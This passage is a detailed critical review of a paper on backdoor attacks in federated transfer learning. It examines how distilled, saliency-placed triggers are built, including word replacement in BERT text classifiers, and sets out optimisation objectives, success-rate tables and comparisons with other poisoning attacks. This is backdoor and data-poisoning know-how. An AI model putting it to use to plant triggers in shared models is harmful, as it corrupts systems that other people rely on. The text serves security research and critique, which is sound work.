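Another version starts from the photograph's own pixels instead of noise. The optimisation then makes only the changes that lower the loss, and the result can look almost transparent. The drawback for the attacker is that any part of the original subject that survives the optimisation still supports the original class. Starting from noise avoids this because the noise erases the subject at once.

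### Replacing words instead of pixels

For text, Arazzi and colleagues use BERT, a pre-trained language model, as the frozen extractor. They replace GradCAM with SHAP, which scores how much each word contributes to a prediction. SHAP builds on the Shapley value from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words of the sentence could be added one at a time.

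Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.5 that an empty film review is negative, 0.6 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "good" alone and 0.8 for "not good". Adding "not" raises the probability by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it follows "good", so its value is the average, 0.4. Adding "good" lowers the probability by 0.4 if it comes first and raises it by 0.2 if it follows "not", so its value is −0.1. The two values add up to 0.3, the difference in probability between the full review and the empty one. An attacker who wants to make this review look positive would replace "not".

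The replacement comes from "refining the knowledge" of the pre-trained model, but Arazzi and colleagues give no algorithm for this step. It is harder for text than for images because words, unlike pixels, cannot change gradually. Gradient matching would naturally produce a vector that falls between the embeddings of entries in BERT's vocabulary, which the attacker would then have to turn into a real word. Arazzi and colleagues do say that the output consists of existing words, and they leave out the LPIPS term because, they argue, such words do not perceptibly alter the text.

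That reasoning is weak, since replacing an important word can change what the sentence means. If the trigger turns "a terrible film" into "a wonderful film", a classifier that calls the review positive is correct, so the attack has not fooled it. The problem is most serious for the IMDB dataset of film reviews, which has only two classes. One word can matter just as much in the other dataset, CARER, which contains short texts labelled with one of six emotions. Arazzi and colleagues do not report checking whether readers would still give the altered texts their original labels.

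### Gaps in the published description

The gradient-matching term differs between the two algorithms in the journal version. In the basic algorithm it is $1-\cos$, which falls as the gradients become more alike. The algorithm with the LPIPS penalty uses $\text{COS}+\lambda\,\text{LPIPS}$, and the equations in both the journal version and the 2024 preprint also use COS. If COS meant cosine similarity, minimising the sum would push the triggered image away from the target class. Maximising it would pull the image towards that class but would also make the trigger as visible as possible. The sum makes sense only if COS is a distance, such as $1-\cos$, which fits the surrounding text's description of a loss on the distance between the gradients.

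Other authors avoid the confusion by making clear that a higher cosine means a closer match. Kim and colleagues write the gradient-matching objective as a cosine to maximise, while *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* describes the distance as a negative cosine.

The penalty contains a similar slip. The second algorithm computes LPIPS between the photograph $B$ and a copy of it, without the trigger in either, so the value is always zero and would not affect the pixels. The measured LPIPS fell, which indicates that the experiments compared the triggered image with the original, as the formula above does. It is also unclear whose photographs the attacker alters, since they come from the public data in the algorithms but from the client's private data in the threat model.

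A more important uncertainty is whether the method makes one trigger for all images or a separate one for each. Both algorithms draw new photographs at every iteration and return a single $\delta$, which implies one trigger for all images. But Arazzi and colleagues call the triggers "dynamic", describe them as generated independently, and show examples whose position and appearance vary with the photograph. The version that starts from a photograph's own pixels also requires a separate trigger for each photograph, but the algorithm sets the starting pixels before it draws any photograph.

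The descriptions and examples fit better with a separate optimisation for each photograph than with a single pattern $\delta$ as large as the whole image, where each mask exposes a different part. A single pattern could reconcile these accounts and would explain the varying positions, but it would not explain the triggers that start from the original pixels.

The two readings produce different kinds of trigger. A shared $\delta$ has to work on dogs, trucks and ships, so it can rely only on features that bring any image closer to the target class. It would also recur throughout the poisoned data, so the head could learn to recognise the pattern itself. A trigger fitted to one photograph can use features peculiar to that photograph, such as an outline that already looks a little like a bird. With enough freedom to do this, it could change the prediction of a clean model.

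## How often the trigger overrides the original label

Arazzi and colleagues tested FB-FTL on nine datasets, and on each, more than two thirds of the triggered inputs received the target label. They also tried fixed patches on four of the datasets, and these almost never worked. The gap is too large to be chance. However, some of the published figures seem to come from an older set-up, and the experiments do not separate the effect of distillation from the effect of covering the subject of the photograph.

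### The main comparison

In the standard set-up, the server pre-trained a ResNet-18 on the public half of each training set, and the researchers split the other half randomly among ten clients. The one malicious client altered 1% of its images, which for CIFAR-10 means 25 of 2,500. In another passage, Arazzi and colleagues put the poisoned images at around 1% of the entire training set, which would be at least ten times as many. The target class varied between experiments, and the results are averages over several runs.

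The main comparison used four image datasets, CIFAR-10, CINIC-10, SVHN and GTSRB. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and is 4.5 times as large. The house numbers in SVHN often have neighbouring digits in the background. GTSRB contains 43 kinds of German traffic sign, many of which share shapes and colours.

Three of the competing attacks each used a fixed patch: a pattern of pixels, a square and a watermark. A fourth, DBA (distributed backdoor attack), normally splits a pattern between several malicious clients. These tests had only one malicious client, and the researchers do not explain how they adapted DBA.

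The remaining competitor, *A3FL* (2023), optimises its trigger. It reports that earlier optimised triggers were fitted only to the malicious clients' local models and became much less effective on the global model, so its attack accounts for the global model's training.

The attack success rates (ASR) were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
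| Square | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Watermark | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| DBA | 1.1% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| A3FL | 31.2% | 24.3% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| FB-FTL | 91.1% | 71.1% | 76.6% | 68.5% |

The patches did roughly as well as no attack. The model attacked with the pixel pattern misclassified 22.1% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 2.5% of the photographs, close to the measured ASR of 2.6%. Only the pixel pattern on GTSRB may have had a small effect, since the same calculation gives 0.2% there.

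A poisoning rate of 1% is a hard test for any attack that has to teach the model a new pattern. For comparison, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on federated learning, let 10% of the clients poison 20 of every 64 images they trained on. The clients could also retrain the whole network.

Dao and colleagues also found an error in A3FL's official code, which lets pixel values in triggered images range from −2 to 2, although valid inputs in their set-up lie between 0 and 1. The attack became much weaker once they corrected this. Arazzi and colleagues do not say which A3FL code they used. If they used the official version, A3FL's true success rate would be lower than the table shows, and FB-FTL's lead would be larger.

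FB-FTL also did little damage to clean accuracy:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 71.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Square | 75.4% | 67.7% | 87.3% | 92.6% |
| A3FL | 73.1% | 65.5% | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| FB-FTL | 81.3% | 70.2% | 89.6% | 94.7% |

The distilled trigger lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, while the square lowered it by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the argument that training on a visible dog labelled "bird" harms the head more than training on a dog covered by bird-like features. But the size of the square's effect is odd, because 25 mislabelled images among 25,000 should not lower a classifier's accuracy by six points.

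### Figures from two set-ups

A likely explanation comes from the 2024 preprint, in which Arazzi and colleagues made 30% of the clients malicious by default and the server mostly combined updates by plain averaging. In the journal version, they reduced the share to 10% and switched to FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates look coordinated. Yet the main table has the same clean accuracies as the preprint, except in the row for DBA, which is new. A3FL's four success rates are also unchanged.

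Independent runs under different conditions are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a point so many times, so the main table probably combines new success rates for FB-FTL and the patches with older figures for everything else. More malicious clients would also make the square's damage to clean accuracy less surprising.

FB-FTL's own success rates changed as follows:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB | Average |
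|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 30% malicious clients | 91.1% | 73.3% | 72.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| Journal, 10% malicious clients, FoolsGold | 91.1% | 71.1% | 76.6% | 68.5% | 76.8% |

The large fall on GTSRB is consistent with a separate experiment, in which the share of attackers made much difference only on that dataset. The rise on SVHN is consistent with the finding that FoolsGold increases FB-FTL's success rate on all four datasets, most strongly on SVHN. With plain averaging and one malicious client, the rates would therefore probably be lower than those in the main table. The choice of aggregator does not explain the advantage over patches, though, because patches had an ASR of 4.1–19.3% in the preprint, where they were used by more malicious clients and mostly faced no defence.

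The CIFAR-10 figure did not change at all, and it is also out of line with a test on unevenly distributed data. In that test, the researchers varied how the classes were spread across the clients, using a parameter $\alpha$ that makes the spread more uneven as it gets smaller:

| Dataset | Very uneven ($\alpha=0.2$) | Less uneven ($\alpha=0.5$) | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 81.1% | 91.1% |
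| CINIC-10 | 76.5% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | 85.0% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| GTSRB | 76.7% | 68.9% | 68.5% |

Arazzi and colleagues explain that when few honest clients have images of the target class, the attacker supplies a larger share of what the head learns about that class. The attack should then be weakest with a random split. On CINIC-10, SVHN and GTSRB, the random split gives about the same result as $\alpha=0.5$, but on CIFAR-10 its result is ten points higher, at 91.1%. That figure may also come from the older set-up, in which case the true rate with one malicious client could be closer to 80%.

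The average ASR is given as 80% in the abstract and "more than 80%" in the list of contributions, but the average in the main table is 76.8%. The claim may have been carried over from the preprint, whose main results average 80.8%, or it may cover all nine datasets, including the medical and text ones, which together average 81.1%. The claim is defensible for all nine, but it overstates the result for the four datasets on which FB-FTL was compared with other attacks.

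### Medical images, text and other networks

The highest attack success rate (ASR) on images was 96.7%, on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans in four classes. The ASR was 83.7% on PathMNIST, which contains images of colorectal cancer tissue in nine classes, and 77.1% on TissueMNIST, which contains images of kidney cells in eight classes. Arazzi and colleagues expected medical images to be difficult because the classes look so alike.

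The attacked models' clean accuracies were 84.6% for PathMNIST, 72.4% for OCTMNIST and 67.2% for TissueMNIST. There are no figures for unattacked models, so it is unknown how much the attack lowered accuracy. Clean accuracy was 3.2 points higher on PathMNIST and 2.0 points higher on OCTMNIST when the attacker used a less visible trigger, which suggests that the basic attack does lower accuracy on those two datasets. A low clean accuracy also makes a high ASR a little easier to reach. On OCTMNIST the model misclassifies 27.6% of clean scans, so an average wrong class receives about 9% of clean scans without any trigger.

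For text, the ASR was 93.4% on the emotion dataset CARER and 71.4% on the IMDB film reviews, with clean accuracy of 93.7% and 87.5% respectively. When the classes were spread very unevenly across the clients, the ASR was 100% on CARER and 71.2% on IMDB. Some of these successes may be texts whose meaning changed when the word was replaced. The IMDB ASR also needs to be compared with the ordinary error rate, because the classifier mislabels roughly one review in eight without the trigger, and with only two classes, any mislabeled review from the non-target class gets the target label. The researchers report no other attack on either text dataset.

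They repeated the image experiments with VGG16 and a small convolutional network, ConvNet:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.1% | 82.2% | 77.8% |
| SVHN | 76.6% | 61.1% | 67.6% |
| GTSRB | 68.5% | 67.5% | 72.2% |

The method works on all three networks, but the attacker made new triggers for each by matching gradients on it separately, so the results do not show whether a trigger made for one network works on another. Nobody has published a test of FB-FTL's triggers across architectures. Transfer would matter if the server kept its extractor private and the attacker had to use a substitute.

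Arazzi and colleagues say that a deeper network such as VGG16 has more parameters to match, which would make the attack harder. The results only weakly support this. The attack did worse on VGG16 than on ResNet-18 for three datasets, but by only one point on GTSRB, and it did 11 points better on CINIC-10.

### Position matters, but the effect of distillation is unknown

The researchers distilled a square trigger at a fixed position in a corner to separate the effect of the trigger's position from that of its distilled content. In another version, they kept this trigger and covered the salient region with random noise.

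| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled patch in a corner | 32.3% | 22.3% | 7.8% | 18.9% | 20.3% |
| Distilled patch in a corner, noise over the salient region | 40.0% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 33.3% | 30.9% |
| Full attack | 91.1% | 73.3% | 72.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% |

Hiding the original subject added about ten points on average, and putting the distilled pixels in its place added another 50. Position therefore matters a great deal, and distilled content alone is not enough to make a corner patch work reliably.

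The 50-point gap is larger than expected if position matters only because a trigger in the middle covers the dog. If the network averages its features over all positions before the head, a trigger in the corner contributes as much as the same trigger in the middle, so the two should perform about equally well once noise has erased the dog. One possible reason for the difference is that the noise activates features of its own, which compete with the trigger. Another is that the corner patch, whose area Arazzi and colleagues do not give, may have been smaller than the salient region, in which case some of the full attack's advantage comes from having more pixels.

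The corner patch also allows a rough comparison between distillation and other kinds of optimisation. Its average of 20.3% is close to the 18.9% of A3FL, whose trigger is optimised but not distilled. Both attacks probably ran under the same conditions, because A3FL's figures and the full attack's figures in the ablation table exactly match those in the preprint. The ablation table's caption probably confuses the poisoning rate with the share of malicious clients, which was 30% in the preprint. It gives a poisoning rate of 30%, against 1% in the main table, and a real difference that large would make the comparison very unfair to A3FL.

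If so, distillation gave no clear advantage over A3FL away from the salient region. The two triggers may have differed in size as well as in how the attacker made them, so this comparison can't establish whether distillation makes a better trigger.

The ablation does show that the pixels in the salient region have to be more than noise. Noise there, even with help from a distilled patch, gave 23–40%, while optimised pixels gave 72–91%. What it leaves open is whether gradient matching is a better way to optimise them than the obvious alternative, which is to raise the probability of the target class directly:

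$$\min_\delta\; -\log p_t(\tilde x)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the photograph with the trigger's pixels $\delta$ inside the same GradCAM mask, and $p_t$ is the network's probability for the target class. This experiment is missing, and a fair version would change only the loss, keeping the mask, the number of optimisation steps, the pixel range and the poisoning rate the same. If the two triggers did equally well, FB-FTL's success would come from covering the subject with any pattern optimised towards the target label. The condensed features would be responsible if gradient matching did better.

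One reason to expect a close result is that the direct loss optimises almost exactly what the ASR measures, while gradient matching does so only indirectly. Another is that other optimised triggers reach similar rates. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) trains triggers as large as the image and reports a success rate of 77.39% for what it calls a zero-shot attack. That is close to FB-FTL's average, although the settings are too different for a direct comparison.

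Arazzi and colleagues also compared saliency maps before and after adding the trigger. In their examples, the network's decision depended on the same region in both cases, and the map was more concentrated around the trigger in the triggered images. They conclude that the trigger has replaced the original features. The maps are consistent with that conclusion, but a trigger made with the direct loss could produce the same maps, since any pattern that determines the prediction should appear salient.

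### How large the region should be

A higher saliency threshold $\tau$ makes the trigger smaller. In tests with values from 0.5 to 0.9, the attack was weaker at 0.8 and 0.9, but lowering the threshold further did not always strengthen it.

A simple model shows how quickly the region shrinks. Suppose saliency has a single peak of height 1 and falls off with distance $r$ as $e^{-r^2/2s^2}$. The region above the threshold is then a disc with area

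$$2\pi s^2\ln(1/\tau)$$

For an image 32 pixels wide and a spread $s$ of six pixels, this gives:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Pixels in the trigger | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 157 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 81 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 2% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the trigger would be about as large as the 5-by-5 patch that Dao and colleagues use on CIFAR-10. A trigger that small would have little room for features of the target class and would leave much of the original subject visible. Arazzi and colleagues give both reasons for the decline.

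They attribute the lack of improvement at low thresholds to overfitting. With more pixels available, gradient matching can reproduce details of the particular target images in its batches as well as features shared by the whole class. This is plausible, since larger distilled datasets do hold more specific information, but it is less clear that the extra details would hurt, because a trigger only has to work on one network that has already learned the class. If a large trigger made with the direct loss also failed to improve, overfitting to example images could not be the reason.

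The best threshold varied, and the researchers say they report results for the optimal one. Choosing the best of five noisy measurements tends to make the final figure slightly too high. The researchers say they used no test data to generate the triggers, but they do not say which images they used to compare the thresholds.

### What a less visible trigger costs

Adding the LPIPS penalty makes the trigger harder to see but usually less effective. The table compares the basic attack with the two versions that use the penalty, one starting from noise and one from the photograph's pixels.

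| Dataset | No penalty | Penalty, starting from noise | Penalty, starting from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| SVHN | 72.1% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| GTSRB | 86.5% | 81.1% | 78.7% |
| PathMNIST | 83.7% | 76.3% | 65.0% |
| OCTMNIST | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| TissueMNIST | 77.1% | 61.4% | 65.2% |

On the four ordinary datasets, either version lowered the attack's success rate by 4.4 points on average. This is a small loss for an attacker, given how much closer the images come to the originals. The trigger can therefore change the prediction without destroying the subject's appearance. The drop was larger on two of the medical datasets, reaching 18.7 points on PathMNIST and 15.7 on TissueMNIST. Their classes differ in fine detail, so a penalty on visible change may remove the differences that the trigger needs.

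SVHN is an exception, because the version that starts from the photograph did better than the basic attack. Arazzi and colleagues suggest that a conspicuous trigger makes the network give more weight to the other digits in the background. A simpler explanation is measurement error.

The paper does not report how many triggered images were tested, but the published success rates suggest there were few. The ablation and the results for the four ordinary datasets in the LPIPS test include 20 separate success rates. Seventeen of them lie within 0.1 percentage points of a multiple of 1/90, compared with about four expected by chance. A test of about 90 triggered images, such as ten from each of nine classes, would produce this pattern. Making a trigger for each image takes time, so a small test would be understandable.

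If that inference is right, one image out of 90 changes a rate by 1.1 points, and the improvement on SVHN comes from four images. The 95% margin of error for a rate of 70% would be about 9 points either way, so most of the differences between architectures and between versions of the loss would be too small to interpret. The main findings would still hold, because the difference between 91% and 40% on CIFAR-10 is 46 images.

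### No independent replication

No other research group appears to have published a replication of FB-FTL, although Arazzi and colleagues link to an anonymous code repository that others could use. A replication would be useful because Dao and colleagues found that most federated backdoor attacks they examined add the trigger after preprocessing steps such as normalisation, whereas a real attacker has to add it to the image beforehand. This mistake can produce triggers with pixel values that no image file can contain. FB-FTL may be especially sensitive to it because the method optimises every pixel of its trigger, and its published algorithms include no step that keeps the values within the valid range.

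## How a distilled trigger differs from a patch, and whether it is a backdoor

A traffic-sign network trained on clean data does not associate a yellow square with any class. If a network classifies a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit, it must have learned to do so from poisoned data. The same inference fails for a distilled trigger, because the network already associates the trigger's pixels with the target class. The trigger might therefore change the prediction of an unpoisoned model. If it did, Arazzi and colleagues would have made an adversarial patch, a pattern optimised to make an ordinary model give a chosen label, and their poisoning step would add little.

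### Differences from a patch

| | Patch trigger | Distilled trigger in FB-FTL |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must learn | That an arbitrary pattern stands for the target class | At most, to give more weight to features it already links to the target class |
| Position | Fixed | Wherever the saliency map exceeds the threshold |
| Evidence for the original class | Stays visible | Mostly covered in the basic version, partly kept in the blended ones |
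| Variation between images | None | Position and shape vary, and probably the pixels too |
| LPIPS on CIFAR-10 | 0.0015 for a square | 0.1346, or about 0.03 for the blended versions |

The blended versions are the two that add a penalty on visible change.

Once a patch backdoor is in place, anyone can trigger it by sticking something like a Post-it note on a sign, without a computer or further access to the model. An FB-FTL attacker needs an image file and a copy of the model, and may also need to run a new optimisation for each photograph. Somebody with all of that could attack an unpoisoned model by altering the image until the prediction changes, so poisoning is worthwhile only if it makes such an attack easier or more reliable.

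The LPIPS values for all four datasets show how much more of the picture FB-FTL changes:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | 0.0058 | 0.0093 |
| A3FL | 0.0020 | 0.0014 | 0.0106 | 0.0175 |
| FB-FTL, basic | 0.1346 | 0.0618 | 0.2903 | 0.1346 |
| FB-FTL, blended, starting from noise | 0.0308 | 0.0087 | 0.1036 | 0.0375 |
| FB-FTL, blended, starting from the photograph | 0.0294 | 0.0076 | 0.0919 | 0.0363 |

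On CIFAR-10 the basic trigger scores about 90 times as high as the square, and the blended triggers about 20 times as high. On GTSRB the blended triggers score only four times as high. (The basic trigger has exactly the same value on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

A trigger with a low LPIPS value can still be conspicuous. LPIPS averages differences over the whole image, so a small bright square in a corner gets a low value even though a person would spot it at once. A faint change across a dog's body gets a higher value, though a person may not notice it. The patches have much lower LPIPS values than the distilled triggers mostly because they leave more of the image unchanged.

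### Do frozen extractors ignore patches?

FB-FTL needs its elaborate trigger only if a frozen extractor discards simple ones. The evidence from AlexNet was mixed. A master's thesis from Turin, *Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing* (Coduri, 2025), offers a better test because it varies only which layers are trained. Coduri adapted pre-trained networks to classify brain scans as one of three kinds of tumour or "no tumour". The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels at a fixed position inside the brain. Coduri added it to 571 scans, 10% of the training set, and labelled them all "no tumour".

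| Network | Layers that trained | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | All | 80.2% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16 | Classifier only | 89.2% | 9.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | All | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | Classifier only | 78.6% | 30.7% |

These success rates exclude scans that already showed no tumour. Freezing the extractor cut the attack success rate by 68 percentage points on one network and 91 on the other. Changing the learning rate did not solve this, because the learning rates that gave good clean accuracy with a frozen extractor also gave a low attack success rate. Coduri found that freezing the extractor also made the model resistant when several clients trained the classifier jointly.

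Even the 30.7% probably overstates the square's effect. The same MobileNetV2 misclassified 21% of clean scans, and some of those mistakes must have been tumours labelled "no tumour". Coduri gives no success rate for scans without the square. The square did have some effect, since adding it lowered overall accuracy by 6.1 points on MobileNetV2 and 3.1 points on VGG-16.

The attack probably failed because the square changed the features that reached the classifier too little. Classifier size does not explain the failure. With their extractors frozen, VGG-16 had about 120 million trainable weights and MobileNetV2 had about 5,000, yet VGG-16 learned the square less well. The importance of the change in features also fits the success of the much larger patch that Saha and colleagues used with a frozen extractor. Arazzi and colleagues' premise holds for small patches and modest amounts of poison,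 but not in general.

In personalised federated learning, each client gets a model adapted to its own data, and in some schemes the clients share only the extractor and keep their heads private. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that poisons only the shared extractor. Its ASR on the clients' personalised models was 94.2% for handwritten digits, 80.9% for Fashion-MNIST and 58.9% for CIFAR-10. An attacker who can shape the extractor can therefore often backdoor models whose heads they never change. In FTL, by contrast, the attacker controls only the head, so they have to find a trigger that the extractor already responds to.

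### Other triggers made from the target class

Several attacks besides FB-FTL obtain such a trigger from images of the target class, without distilling anything.

*Narcissus* (2022) is a clean-label attack, meaning that the attacker never changes a label. It adds noise that points towards the target class to images that already belong to that class, so a person checking the data sees, for example, birds labelled "bird". The attacker needs only representative examples of the target class and alters at most 0.05% of the training data, or 25 images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. The reported success rates are 30 to 64 times those of earlier clean-label attacks, even though the earlier attackers knew the entire training set. The ratio is that large partly because the earlier attacks did badly under these conditions.

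*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* gives the clearest recipe. For a target class $t$, each malicious client solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{x\in D_t}-\log p_t(x+\delta)\qquad\text{with every pixel of }\delta\text{ within }\pm\epsilon$$

where $D_t$ is the client's own images of the class and $p_t$ is the model's probability for it. The resulting pattern makes a photograph of a bird look even more like a bird to the network, and the attacker later adds it to photographs of other things. The objective is close to the direct one that the FB-FTL experiments left out, except that it starts from images of the target class.

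In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 30 of 100 clients were malicious. They behaved honestly for 200 rounds, until the shared model had nearly finished learning. They then made a trigger for each of the ten classes, repeatedly averaging their versions so that the result reflected all their data. A trigger could change each pixel by at most 16/255 of its range. From then on, the malicious clients trained on correctly labeled images containing the triggers. The average ASR was 88.8%, and clean accuracy was 89.9%. Enlarged for display, the trigger for "ship" looks like a ship.

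*Bad-PFL* (2025) applies a similar idea to personalised federated learning. It uses features found in natural images as the trigger, so clients that train on ordinary images of the target class also strengthen the model's response to the trigger.

Unlike these, FB-FTL replaces part of the picture instead of adding a faint pattern to all of it. It also works with less control over the model, since it cannot change the extractor. Like them, it uses a trigger that a clean network should already respond to.

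### How well such a trigger works without poisoning

*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* includes the control experiment that FB-FTL lacks. The researchers trained a second ResNet-18 with no malicious clients, then added the same triggers to its test images. The average attack success rate was 77.4% on this clean model, compared with 88.8% on the poisoned model.

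The contribution of poisoning is the difference:

$$\text{gain}=\text{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}=88.8\%-77.4\%=11.4\text{ points}$$

The attacker could therefore have achieved about seven eighths of the attack's success without changing the training data. The gain from changing it ranged from 4 points for frogs to 20 for cars. Ordinary mistakes cannot explain much of the 77.4%, because the clean model classified 90.6% of photographs correctly. The attacker fitted the triggers to a different training run, so triggers fitted to the clean model itself might have done even better.

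The trigger is an adversarial perturbation by the usual definition, because nobody planted anything in the second model. The researchers call this result a "zero-shot backdoor attack", but the term "backdoor" fits only the gain of 11.4 points.

A simple model shows how a little poisoning can help a good trigger and do almost nothing for a patch. Define the margin of a triggered image as the score of the target class minus the score of its strongest rival. The attack succeeds when the margin is above zero. Suppose the margins of different images follow a bell curve, and poisoning raises them all by the same amount. Going from 77.4% to 88.8% takes a rise of about 0.47 standard deviations. The same rise from other starting points gives:

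| ASR on a clean model | ASR after the same rise |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 77.4% | 88.8% |

The first row is like a patch, which starts with only the ordinary error rate. Its margins are so far below zero that a small change in the head raises very few of them above zero. The same poison has a much larger effect when the trigger already brings most images close to the target class.

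FB-FTL's objective also points towards success on a clean model. In the last layer, gradient matching mostly aligns the direction of the features. If it succeeded completely, the features $h$ of a triggered image would be a positive multiple $c$ of the features $h'$ of a real target image. For a linear head $W$ without a bias, the scores would then be

$$Wh=c\,Wh'$$

and the class with the highest score would be the same for both images. The original head would give the target label before any poisoning. Real triggers only approximate this, and the heads in FB-FTL have two or four layers, so the argument shows the direction of the optimisation and not how far it gets.

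### What FB-FTL's own experiments suggest

Arazzi and colleagues do not report how often their trigger works on a model trained only by honest clients, but some of their other tests are informative. In one, they raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 50%, and the ASR barely changed on CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and SVHN. If the model were learning to recognise the trigger from the poison, five times as much poison should have raised the ASR, at least on CINIC-10 and SVHN, where the trigger still failed on more than a fifth of images.

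Another test kept one malicious client and varied the total number of clients. Raising the total from 10 to 100 lowered the ASR by at most 5 points, and the ASR stayed above 60% on all four datasets. With 100 clients, each has 250 CIFAR-10 images. If the poisoning rate was still 1% of the malicious client's data, the attacker altered two or three images out of 25,000. It is hard to see how two or three images could teach the model a behaviour that more than 60% of triggered images activate.

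One complication is FoolsGold, the aggregation rule in the standard set-up. Arazzi and colleagues found that it gave malicious clients full weight while reducing the weight of honest ones, so a single attacker among 100 may have counted for much more than one hundredth. Since the rule changes only how the server combines updates, the higher ASR with FoolsGold suggests that the malicious updates do contribute something. (The head may also learn less when the server discounts most of the honest updates, and a poorly trained head could be easier to fool.)

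The best evidence for a real backdoor comes from GTSRB, where the ASR rose from around 70% with one malicious client in ten to nearly 100% when half the clients were malicious. Arazzi and colleagues argue that because the signs are similar, the distilled features are less distinctive and need reinforcement from more attackers. In the margin model, many triggered signs would fall just short of the target class until the poison moved the boundary. However, GTSRB was also the only one of the four datasets with a two-layer head instead of a four-layer one, so the difference may not come entirely from the signs.

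The higher ASR on unevenly distributed data is harder to interpret because the models also became less accurate, and a weaker model would be easier to fool with or without poison. On SVHN, clean accuracy fell from 89.2% in the least uneven of these settings to 74.2% in the most uneven. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* also reports that uneven data raised the ASR, by 4.9 points, and suggests that models trained on such data are simply more vulnerable.

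My best reading of all this would be a mixture, if the paper's measurements are reliable.

On CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and SVHN, the trigger would probably achieve most of the attack's success without any poisoning. On GTSRB, poisoning can add about 30 percentage points to the attack success rate when half the clients are malicious.

### Whether the effect lasts after the attacker leaves

Arazzi and colleagues also had the malicious client participate only in the first ten epochs of federated training, then trained for ten more with honest clients alone. The ASR fell by about 5% on average. They take this as a sign that the backdoor is durable because it relies on features in the frozen extractor. An adversarial patch would produce the same result for the same reason. Honest training would remove whatever the poison had added to the head, but the trigger would still work because the extractor had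 not changed.

Ten epochs is also a short test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, removed the attackers after 400 rounds and followed the model for more than 1,000 rounds. Their own backdoor stayed effective, while an ordinary patch backdoor gradually faded.

Their explanation of that difference bears directly on FB-FTL. A trigger that behaves like an adversarial perturbation, they argue, may only push inputs across a decision boundary. The model never forms a separate backdoor task, so honest updates that move the boundary can undo the attack. They therefore optimise a trigger $T$ to make the model's output on a triggered image as different as possible from its output on the clean one:

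$$\min_T\;\cos\big(f(x+T),\,f(x)\big)$$

Poisoned training then connects that unusual output to the attacker's label. The trigger does not have to resemble the target class at all.

The separation may be less complete than they suggest, because a pattern that drastically changes the current model's output is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) takes the opposite approach and optimises the trigger and the poisoned model together so that the backdoor task aligns with the main one. It reports successful attacks on ten methods of personalised federated learning, so an attack can evidently succeed even when the backdoor task is close to the main task.

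When the whole network keeps training, a trigger fitted to one set of weights can stop working as the weights change. This should matter least in FTL, where the frozen extractor keeps producing the same features for the same trigger. Honest clients also need a head that recognises those features, since real images of the target class have them too, so honest training could strengthen the effect. Wang and colleagues did not test triggers of this kind with a frozen extractor, so their argument does not show how long FB-FTL would last.

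### Whether the original label is still right

Covering the subject of a photograph can change its correct label, just as replacing a word can change the correct label of a film review. A stop sign with a small square on it is still a stop sign. But if FB-FTL covers most of a dog with pixels that resemble a bird, "dog" is less clearly the correct label, and "bird" may be a reasonable one.

In images of house numbers, a few well-placed strokes turn a 3 into an 8. A trigger distilled from the class "8" and placed over the digit is likely to add those strokes, so a person, like the model, might read an 8. The same could happen with tissue samples, where two classes often differ in texture and the trigger replaces the texture that determined the diagnosis.

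Arazzi and colleagues offer the blended versions as a way to preserve the image's main content. That is a good reply for CIFAR-10, where these versions kept most of the attack's success, and probably for CINIC-10, where the LPIPS values were even lower. It is weaker for SVHN, where the blended triggers have LPIPS values of 0.09–0.10, not far below the 0.13 of the basic CIFAR-10 trigger that the penalty was supposed to improve on. The paper gives no LPIPS values for the medical datasets.

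LPIPS also cannot tell whether a label has changed, because a small stroke that turns one digit into another may alter the image very little. A direct test would show the triggered images to people who do not know the original labels, and count only the images that they still label correctly:

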